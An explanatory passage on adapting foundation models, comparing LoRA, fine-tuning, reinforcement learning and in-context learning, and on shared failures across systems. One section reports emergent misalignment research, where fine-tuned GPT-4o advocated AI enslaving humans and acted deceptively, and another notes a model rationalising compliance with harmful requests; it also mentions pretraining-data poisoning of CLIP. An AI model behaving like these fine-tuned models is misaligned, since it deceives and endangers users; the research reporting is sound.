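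LoRA seems to lose little accuracy compared with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues used LoRA to adapt the language model RoBERTa, training 0.3 million parameters, and got an average score of 87.2 on a standard set of language tests. Full fine-tuning of all 125 million parameters scored 86.4. With two larger models, the gaps were 0.1 and 0.2 points. The researchers took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier publications, so it is safer to treat the two methods as equally accurate than to conclude that LoRA is better.

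### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

The website's model only has to do one task, but companies that build chatbots want a model that responds sensibly to almost any request. They usually train it in two further stages.

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on requests paired with good answers. The loss is still next-token cross-entropy, computed over the answer. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier findings about instruction tuning. The FLAN model, fine-tuned on a wide variety of tasks written as instructions, became much better at tasks outside that set. The LIMA study found that supervised fine-tuning works mainly by teaching the format of a good answer, while the content comes from pretraining.

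In reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem without being shown an answer, and training makes the attempts that score higher more probable. The score can come from a model of human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the result. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, which takes each attempt's score, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same problem, and divides by their standard deviation. If two attempts out of eight are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers it for those in the wrong ones. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

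### Accuracy on shifted data

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, found that full fine-tuning beats linear probing only on test cases that resemble the task's training data. One might expect it to do better wherever there are enough labels, since it can do everything that linear probing can and more. Kumar and colleagues adapted pretrained image models to six tasks and tested them on ten shifted datasets. In one case the training images were sketches and the test images were photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things.

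| Method | Average accuracy, task's own distribution | Average accuracy, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The seven-point loss on shifted data is an average over ten datasets with very different results. Three of them, including the sketch dataset, had gaps of 18 to 24 points and account for most of the loss. On satellite images, with training data from North America and test data from Africa and Europe, linear probing scored 36.6% and full fine-tuning 32.0%. Full fine-tuning did better on two datasets, both designed to copy the original data closely.

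Kumar and colleagues explain the loss with a two-layer linear network, in which the first layer computes features and the second combines them into an answer. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The model only has to learn to multiply this feature by 2. In the task's data, however, x₂ is always zero. Linear probing learns the multiplier from x₁ alone, and its answers are then right for x₂ too. Full fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of, say, zero and adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. With very small training steps, it ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂, where the coefficient of x₂ is unchanged because x₂ was zero in every training example. The model is correct on the task's data, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but if x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, it answers 1.25 instead of 2.

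The same reasoning suggests the remedy in the last row of the table. If the developer trains the classifier first, the multiplier is already 2 when full fine-tuning begins, so no error remains to distort the feature. Stopping full fine-tuning early doesn't work as well. Kumar and colleagues proved that in their linear network, with perfect features and a randomly initialised classifier, full fine-tuning is worse than linear probing on shifted data throughout training. Even when they chose both methods' settings using the shifted test data, which a real developer couldn't do, linear probing scored 67.1% against 61.3% for full fine-tuning.

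The evidence for this mechanism in real networks is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the linear network, features in directions that the task data doesn't cover don't change. Kumar and colleagues measured feature changes in a real network on animal photographs. Full fine-tuning changed the features of shifted images by 0.0167 on average and those of ordinary images by 0.0188, a small difference in the predicted direction. Training the classifier first made both changes about twenty times smaller.

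Fine-tuning a current language model to write answers keeps the pretrained output layer, so no untrained classifier distorts the features. Narrow training can still harm other abilities. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning on mathematics lowered performance on six benchmarks outside mathematics, while reinforcement learning preserved it.

Some of this harm is temporary. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little on some other tests and got worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science questions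 and from 64.2% to 68.9% on following instructions. Repetition helped more than variety when the number of training steps and the batch size were the same. Training on 2,500 examples eight times gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for training on 20,000 examples once. The recovery depended on good solutions and a capable model, and a much more aggressive training schedule eventually made the model worse at everything, including mathematics.

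### Does fine-tuning add abilities or bring them out?

Ren and colleagues wrote partly in response to Chu and colleagues, whose title had become a slogan. Chu and colleagues trained and tested Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, on two tasks whose rules could change. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The new rule was given in the prompt each time.

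Supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy under the new card rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 15.0%. For navigation steps described in text, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 1.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 91.8%. The drop to 1.3% is hard to explain unless the model was ignoring the stated rule. The evidence that reinforcement learning generalises is weaker, at least for the cards, where accuracy rose by 3.5 points and the model still failed most of the time. Chu and colleagues also needed some supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, to make the model's output regular enough to score.

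The comparison may have been unfair to supervised fine-tuning. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning typically uses many attempts at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning uses one correct solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per problem, raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning on one solution per problem scored lower. It matched reinforcement learning when trained on the same number of attempts, about 138,000, even though some 98,000 of these ended in wrong answers. It scored higher than reinforcement learning when 90% of the attempts came from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from a larger model.

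That last recipe weakens the conclusion, because the solutions came mostly from reinforcement learning. The scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, also look odd. Guessing should give about 10%, yet one of the supervised models scored 1.1%, probably because it failed to give its answers in the expected form. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 45.7%, and this gap alone adds 3.7 points to the difference between their averages over twelve tasks. Some of what looks like better generalisation may therefore be better formatting. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that seemed to beat supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning until someone corrected bugs in the training code.

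*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model, the version before this training, could not. It uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A large k reveals abilities that a single attempt would miss. For example, a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts.

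With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead after 128 attempts. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base models also overtook the others in programming, where guesses hardly ever pass the tests. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions,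 did widen that range.

Several 2026 results agree with Yue and colleagues about ordinary reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern for factual questions, where the trained models' advantage narrowed steadily as the number of attempts rose towards 256.

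Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, traced most of the improvement from reinforcement learning to a small number of words. On one attempt at each of 120 competition problems, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% and a copy trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. They then generated solutions with the base model, but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35% by itself. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so the base model's variety still helped. The trained model's choices also mattered, because giving more weight to the base model's own most probable answers brought no consistent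 gain on these problems.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a task small enough for the researchers to know exactly what was in the pretraining data. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pretrained a model on an artificial language in which fixed rules shorten strings of symbols. One rule might replace "ae" with "c", and another "bc" with "a". The model then had to reduce a long string to a single symbol within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time. The base model solved no problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve problems in both groups within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine rules, for example by going directly from "bae" to "a", although the pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

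The base model had already learned every rule that a shortcut combines, but not how to combine them. Reinforcement learning reliably produced shortcuts only if the pretraining data had contained enough sequences of several reductions. The same number of isolated reductions was not enough. Abdulsalam and colleagues got a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logical circuits. The model even applied one type of shortcut that the training had never required, correctly on seven of nine circuits.

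The results for models that use search tools are less convincing. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave each model 64 attempts at 100 questions that needed two searches, the second depending on the first. The base model solved 77 questions, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 81, and the model given supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training problems solved 73. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning extends what such a model can do. However, the reinforcement learning model solved five questions that the base model missed and missed one that the base model solved, a difference that could easily be chance. It solved nine that the supervised model missed and missed one that the supervised model solved, which is harder to attribute to chance. *KARL* (2026) reports a search model that did better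 in two attempts than its base model did in sixteen, but sixteen may be too few, since the base models in the Yue experiments often needed more to catch up.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a "new" ability. The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so a base model could in principle produce any answer, given enough attempts. A useful definition therefore has to specify how many attempts count. If the limit is about a thousand, ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics seems mostly to bring out abilities the base model already has, while distillation adds some new ones. Reinforcement learning can also build new procedures from familiar steps if some of the training problems are easy enough to earn a reward. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that easier problems are needed because the model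 fails every attempt at the problems that most require a new method, and so learns nothing from them. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, and longer training of larger models might give different results.

### Generalising further than intended

Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour much further than the developer wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. When asked about things unrelated to code, the model then said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese summary of the version in *Nature*, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The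 original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions. The questions were chosen for the test, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

Three controls help rule out the code itself as the cause. Training on secure code had no such effect, as *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts, and neither did training on insecure code presented as material for a security course. According to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the effect was also absent when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code. In the last two controls, the code was much the same as in the training that produced the effect, but writing it no longer harmed the user.

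The best current explanation is that the model learned during pretraining to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones, and that fine-tuning strengthens one of them. A model fine-tuned to harm users in one way then becomes more likely to harm them in other ways, as a malicious character would. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested this by finding a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. Removing activity along these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding activity along them to a model that had not been trained on the bad data produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 45.4%.

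The removal is the more informative part of this experiment, since it is not very surprising that a model behaves badly when someone amplifies its representation of a villain. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial requests and answers based on the same content did. The training data probably has to show the assistant itself behaving like a villain.

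This doesn't explain why the model becomes malicious beyond code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that general misalignment is easier to induce than narrow misalignment. That would fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model already has, because strengthening it takes a smaller change than learning when to switch it on and off.

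Harmless data can have unwanted effects too. Ren and colleagues found that the mathematics training that improved Qwen3's programming and science also made it more likely to answer harmful requests. In its written reasoning, the model justified complying, for instance by concluding that a request was "for educational purposes". The deterioration was much smaller when the training examples contained only the final solutions, so the model had probably learned to work through obstacles in mathematics and then did the same with refusals.

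## Adaptation by prompting

The film website could also adapt the model by prompting, which requires no training run and at most a handful of labelled reviews. The same copy of the model can serve a law firm a second later. It is less clear what the model gains from the examples in a prompt, and whether it can use them to learn a task that was missing from its training data.

### Two prompts for one task

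A zero-shot prompt consists of an instruction and the new case:

> Is this film review favourable or unfavourable? "I looked at my watch four times before the interval." Verdict:

A few-shot prompt also includes some solved cases:

> "The best two hours I have spent in a cinema this year." Verdict: favourable.
>
> "A promising start, and then nothing happens." Verdict: unfavourable.
>
> "I looked at my watch four times before the interval." Verdict:

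With both prompts, the model computes next-token probabilities, as in pretraining, and the website compares the probabilities of the two verdicts, "unfavourable" and "favourable". After the zero-shot prompt, "unfavourable" might get 0.05 and "favourable" 0.02, with the remaining probability spread over other continuations, such as "The reviewer was bored". After the few-shot prompt, the two verdicts might get 0.90 and 0.06, partly because the examples show that one of these two words comes next.

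Zhao describes the examples as temporary training data. The weights hold a general procedure learned in pretraining, while the activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt, hold what it has extracted about this task. This information does not carry over to the next prompt. Models for tables work similarly, with labelled rows in place of reviews.

### GPT-3

GPT-2 had shown only traces of this ability. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained eight models, from one with 125 million parameters up to GPT-3, and tested them by prompting alone. Their few-shot prompts usually had 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048-token context window. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers, usually averaging over tokens so that longer answers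 were not at a disadvantage.

The table gives GPT-3's accuracy on four tests, along with the scores of an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 that had been fine-tuned to answer questions.

| Test | Zero-shot | One example | Few-shot | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% | – |
| TriviaQA | 64.3% | 68.0% | 71.2% | 60.5% |
| WebQuestions | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
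| Natural Questions | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% | 36.6% |

In LAMBADA, the answer is always the last word of a sentence, but nothing in the text indicates this, so a language model also gives some probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues therefore wrote the examples as sentences with a blank at the end. This raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20, so a model apparently has to be large to benefit from this format. On WebQuestions, GPT-3's few-shot score was nearly three times its zero-shot score, and Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions or the style of the answers were unlike its training data.

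These gains don't show whether GPT-3 learned the tasks from the prompt or recognised them from pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately defined in-context learning to cover both. In *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of systems that learn how to learn, Hoppmann and Scholz (2026) still find it difficult to say how far such abilities are genuine meta-learning.

The Stanford report's formal account of adaptation leaves out in-context learning, so it can't settle the matter. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that filling this gap may require examining the inside of the architecture, and mention a theory that some of them were developing.

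### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treat the examples in a prompt as evidence about which task the model is facing. They observe that a model predicts text better if it works out what kind of document it is reading. In a short biography, for example, a nationality often follows the name. If a prompt contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the model can infer the same pattern and continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

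In probabilities, this is

p(output | prompt) = the sum, over all tasks, of p(output | task, prompt) × p(task | prompt).

Suppose the model has learned from its training data that a one-word verdict after a film review usually rates the whole film (prior probability 0.9) but sometimes rates only the acting (0.1). The website needs verdicts on the acting, and its examples resemble "Superb performances in a dreary film. Verdict: favourable." Each example has a probability of 0.2 if the task is to rate the whole film and 0.8 if it is to rate the acting, so each one multiplies the odds of the acting task by four. The last column of the table gives the model's probability of "favourable" for a new review, "Beautifully shot, woodenly acted", if that verdict has a probability of 0.8 under the whole-film task and 0.2 under the acting task.

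| Examples | Odds, acting to whole film | Probability of the acting task | Probability of "favourable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Three examples are enough to reverse this conclusion. Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, such a model makes the best possible predictions if each example adds more information about the task than the prompt's unnatural form removes. The form is unnatural because a biography hardly ever goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can. Longer examples help because the inputs, as well as the answers, provide evidence about the task. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, used a different theory to reach a similar conclusion, that in-context learning is more about identifying a task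 than learning it.

On this account, a prompt can't teach a task with a prior probability of zero, since zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Xie and colleagues assume that the prompt's task appeared in pretraining, but they also tested prompts where it didn't. They used small Transformers pretrained on an artificial language with five hidden patterns. In-context learning worked for these five patterns and failed for five new ones.

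The theory fits real models only approximately. In the worked example, the odds are the same whatever order the examples come in. But when Xie and colleagues put the same four examples into all 24 possible orders, their small Transformer's accuracy varied by 10 to 40 percentage points. Unlike the worked example, their full theory doesn't treat the examples as independent, but that is still a lot of variation. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models also violate the martingale property, which requires a Bayesian's current forecast to equal the average of the forecasts it expects to make after seeing more data.

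### Tasks missing from the training data

With a language model, it is hard to establish that a task was absent from pretraining. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, avoided this problem by training small Transformers from scratch on nothing but linear regression. Each task was a list of eight hidden numbers, w. A prompt contained up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs, x, and one output,

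y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₈x₈ + noise.

The model had to predict the output for each new set of inputs. The researchers drew the hidden numbers from a bell curve and varied the number of different tasks in pretraining.

They compared the model with two ideal methods. One does exactly what the Bayesian account prescribes. It gives every pretraining task the same prior probability and all other tasks zero, then averages over the pretraining tasks according to how well each fits the examples. The other is ridge regression, which estimates the hidden numbers directly from the examples as

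ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where X is the table of inputs, y is the list of outputs, σ² is the variance of the noise and I is the identity matrix. This is the best method when the hidden numbers could be any draw from the bell curve.

With up to about 64 pretraining tasks, the Transformer behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. As the number of tasks grew, it did much better on new tasks than that method could, and eventually almost matched ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more examples of the same tasks made the model more like the first method below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it. The first method would still have given a lower pretraining loss, so the model could solve new tasks only because it did not fit its training data perfectly.

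This refutes the strict version of the Bayesian account, in which the prior is the list of pretraining tasks, but not Bayesian updating in general, because ridge regression is itself Bayesian, with the bell curve as its prior. The Transformer acted as if it had a much broader prior than its training data justified. The new tasks came from the same bell curve as the old ones, so solving them mostly meant filling gaps between familiar tasks.

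Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, removed a region of tasks from pretraining. Each task was a list of ten hidden numbers with a fixed overall size, so tasks differed only in direction, like arrows from the centre of a globe to its surface. The pretraining tasks came from a cap around the north pole. A 90-degree cap covers the northern hemisphere, a 120-degree cap extends to 30 degrees south, and a 180-degree cap covers the whole globe. They trained models on caps of different sizes and tested them on tasks as far as the south pole.

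Models trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Above about 120 degrees, they did about equally well in every direction, including directions they had not seen in training. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, this threshold rose to about 135 degrees. A Bayesian whose prior covers only the cap can do no better at the south pole than choose the nearest task on the cap's edge. Transformers trained on caps of 45 degrees or more did better than that.

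The size of the cap is a little misleading, because a cap of 120 degrees covers three quarters of the surface of an ordinary globe but about 94% of all directions in ten dimensions. High dimension doesn't explain the change, though, since it came at about the same angle with only three hidden numbers. The missing tasks were also closely related to the training tasks. Every direction outside a cap of 120 degrees has its opposite inside the cap, so a model that can handle the opposite task need only reverse the sign of its answers to handle the missing one.

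Narrow training also has an advantage. Goddard and colleagues found that, when the prompt had only a few examples, models trained on small caps did better inside their cap than ordinary least squares, which makes no assumption about the direction. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes a related trade-off, in which giving unusual tasks more weight in pretraining helps when the test tasks differ from the training tasks but hurts when training data are limited.

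These experiments leave out most of what makes language difficult. Every task in the main experiments was a linear function, so a model could learn one procedure and apply it to all of them. Nobody knows how to count the tasks in a large collection of text, or how to measure the angle between summarising a contract and judging a review. Goddard and colleagues also cite studies in which transformers largely failed, even in toy settings, when the relation between inputs and outputs was of a new kind or when the test tasks were at right angles to all the training tasks.

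A more realistic test is to give language models arithmetic problems with altered rules and have them infer the rule from examples. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models scored about 20% with no examples, because the ordinary answer was still right that often. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano improved steadily up to about 32 examples and then levelled off, while two models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer showed no clear improvement. The larger models can therefore pick up a rule that conflicts with what they learned in training. The rule may not have been new to them, though, since it might combine familiar operations.

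### Facts in the input and facts in the weights

A website with a few thousand labelled reviews could put many of them into the prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model made-up facts, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked it about things that followed from those facts.

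One dataset described fictional celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". For half of them, the name always came before the description, and the test gave the description and asked for the name. The model almost always answered correctly when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost always incorrectly after fine-tuning on it.

A score near zero is odd on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing gives 25%. Lampinen and colleagues explain that the fine-tuned model always chose names that had appeared at the end of a training example, and the right answers had never appeared there. Fine-tuning had therefore failed to teach the model the reversed fact and had also taught it a misleading pattern.

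Prompting had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on other tests, including reversals of nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". On syllogisms ("All glon are yomp. All troff are glon."), fine-tuning did better than chance, but prompting did much better. In the largest dataset, which had 110 categories of animals and objects under invented names, fine-tuning alone got some reversals right, perhaps because related facts provided another way to reach the answer. When the training data stated only which larger class a category belonged to, prompting was hardly better than fine-tuning at inferring other facts about it.

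The researchers also combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the facts into a prompt, had a model write out what followed from them, and added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. This often did better than prompting alone. It takes more computation during training, but the model no longer needs the whole dataset in its input for every question. The original facts already implied these conclusions, so fine-tuning seems to make poor use of what the training text doesn't state outright.

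In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) got a different result with artificial grammars. They gave 18 open models up to 1,024 strings of symbols that followed a grammar, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to new grammatical strings than to ungrammatical ones, including strings with only small errors. Fine-tuning was better on new strings from the same grammar, though a few models did nearly as well with prompting. On strings from a different grammar, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if the new grammar was close to the original.

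The two studies are compatible because they test different things. A question about Daphne Barrington depends on one fact, which a model can look up and reverse if it is in the input. A grammar is a pattern spread over hundreds of strings, and fine-tuning can go through them many times (50 in this experiment). Ghosh and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons conflicted because conditions were unequal, for instance when researchers used different numbers of examples or stopped fine-tuning after a single pass. For the website, this suggests using the prompt for facts that the model must reason about, such as a list of this week's films, and fine-tuning for a style of judgement that takes thousands of reviews to convey.

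### More examples and different wording

Current models accept far longer prompts than GPT-3 did, but more examples don't always help. According to *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512, and the model ran out of memory with 1,024. A drop of three points could be chance, but *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that performance rose and then fell in every model it tested, dropping sharply beyond about 900 examples. In that study, three examples in the prompt worked as well as fine-tuning on 5,000, but fine-tuning kept improving with more data while prompting got worse.

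Long prompts are difficult for models even when they contain the material the model needs. *CL-bench* (2026) tests whether models can learn new material from a long input and apply it. Every model did worse as the input grew. GPT-5.1 held up best, but solved only 16.2% of tasks with inputs longer than about 32,000 tokens. Longer reasoning helped many of the models on long inputs, and newer models may do better.

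The wording of the prompt also matters. Ghosh and colleagues found that replacing a grammar's symbols while keeping its structure affected the results of prompting but not of fine-tuning. They gave the models no instructions, because different models may interpret the same instruction differently. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) derive an upper limit on the error of in-context learning and show that a model's sensitivity to the template, the fixed wording around the examples, depends on the number of examples. We would expect this under the Bayesian account, because the template is also evidence about the task and matters most when there is little other evidence.

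The website can deal with this by trying several wordings and keeping the one that works best, but it needs labelled reviews to compare them. Brown and colleagues similarly chose the number of examples for some tests by trying a few values on separate labelled data. A few-shot score can therefore depend on many more labelled cases than the prompt contains.

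## Many systems built on one model

The film website, the law firm and thousands of other organisations can use the same weights. Each adapts the model in its own way, but much of what the adapted versions do comes from the same pretraining. If the base model is good at recognising irony, that improves both the website's verdicts and the law firm's reading of emails. Both will probably also inherit a mistake such as misreading a dialect. Fine-tuning could correct it, but only if the fine-tuning examples happen to include that dialect.

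### One repair, one flaw

Bommasani and colleagues describe this homogenisation as both an advantage and a liability, because improvements can spread in the same way as flaws, though in practice a repair may take longer. A company whose website sends prompts to the developer's servers gets the repaired model as soon as the developer installs it. A company that fine-tuned its own copy has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, and may never hear about the flaw. In 2021 companies that adapted a model had no automatic way to report problems to its developer, so several could find the same fault without anyone tracing it to the base model.

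The 2021 report compares foundation models to operating systems, which are also attractive targets for attackers because so many applications depend on them. An attacker could plant malicious examples in the pretraining data. In one experiment, altering only two of three million examples was enough to attack a model like CLIP. An application can also inherit a weakness from an ability it doesn't use. CLIP identified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. A facial recognition system built on CLIP doesn't need to read text, but an attacker might still evade it by wearing clothes with writing on them.

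Sharing one model can also improve security, as sharing an operating system can. The maker of an operating system can spend far more on security than the maker of any one program, and the programs that run on it benefit. Similarly, a model that resists inputs designed to fool it can keep that resistance after adaptation. The applications built on it still need their own defences, as programs do on a secure operating system.

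### Counting the people every system fails

Suppose that 10,000 qualified people each apply to three employers, and that each employer's screening system wrongly rejects 10% of them.

| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if the systems err independently | People, if all three use one model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,290 | 9,000 |
| One | 2,430 | 0 |
| Two | 270 | 0 |
| Three | 10 | 1,000 |

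Both columns contain 3,000 wrongful rejections, so anyone who checked the employers one at a time would see no difference. But a single shared model shuts out 10% of the applicants completely, compared with 0.1% for independent systems. The 10% is an upper limit, and employers who adapted the shared model differently would probably fall between the two figures.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term "outcome homogenisation" for this effect and a way to measure it. If f₁, f₂, …, f_k are the failure rates of k systems, then

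H = (share of people whom all k systems fail) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_k).

The denominator is the expected rate if the systems failed independently. H is 1 for the independent systems in the table and 100 for the shared model.

H is hard to compare between settings because its maximum depends on the failure rates. Three identical systems that each fail half of all people have an H of only 4. H can also exceed 1 when the systems share nothing. Suppose half the applicants have unusual CVs, each system independently rejects 20% of them, and no system rejects anyone else. Each system rejects 10% of applicants overall, but all three reject 0.4%, four times the 0.1% expected from the overall rates.

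Commercial systems from different companies fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their errors were independent. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined three systems on each of eleven datasets and found this pattern on every dataset. On IMDB film reviews, the systems of Google, Amazon and Baidu had error rates of 13.6%, 21.9% and 48.4%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on 1.4% of the reviews, but they were all wrong on 4.3%.

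Toups and colleagues deliberately did not correct for difficulty, because a case that is hard for one kind of system may be easy for another. This is reasonable, but the excess agreement among models doesn't by itself show that shared components are the cause. Human dermatologists, who share no software, were even more likely than the models to get the same skin images right and wrong.

The same study found that competition did little to help the people whom every system failed. When one system improved from one year to the next, cases that both its rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it corrected.

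### Can adaptation restore variety?

The 2022 study also tested whether sharing components makes failures coincide. The researchers first trained simple models to predict different things about people in census data, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. H was generally higher when the models learned from the same people than when they learned from different people in the same census. The error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

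The results for foundation models were less clear. Bommasani and colleagues built pairs of image models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, though the researchers had expected them to have the fewest because they shared no pretrained weights. Linear probing of CLIP produced fewer shared failures, and full fine-tuning produced the fewest. The researchers suggest that the models trained from scratch had all learned peculiarities of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's broader pretraining protected the others from this.

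With the language model RoBERTa, linear probing again produced more uniform results than fine-tuning. A method that changed only 0.08% of the weights produced results about as uniform as full fine-tuning did, so the proportion of shared weights is a poor guide to how similar the results will be. The language tests used different texts for each task and could compare results only by gender, so they are weak evidence about individuals.

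Adaptation can therefore restore some variety, especially if it changes the model's features. But the models in these experiments did different tasks, so we can't tell from the results how often three employers would reject the same person if they adapted one model to the same job.

### Different models with the same mistakes

An employer could try to avoid the problem by using a different language model from its competitors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. For 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

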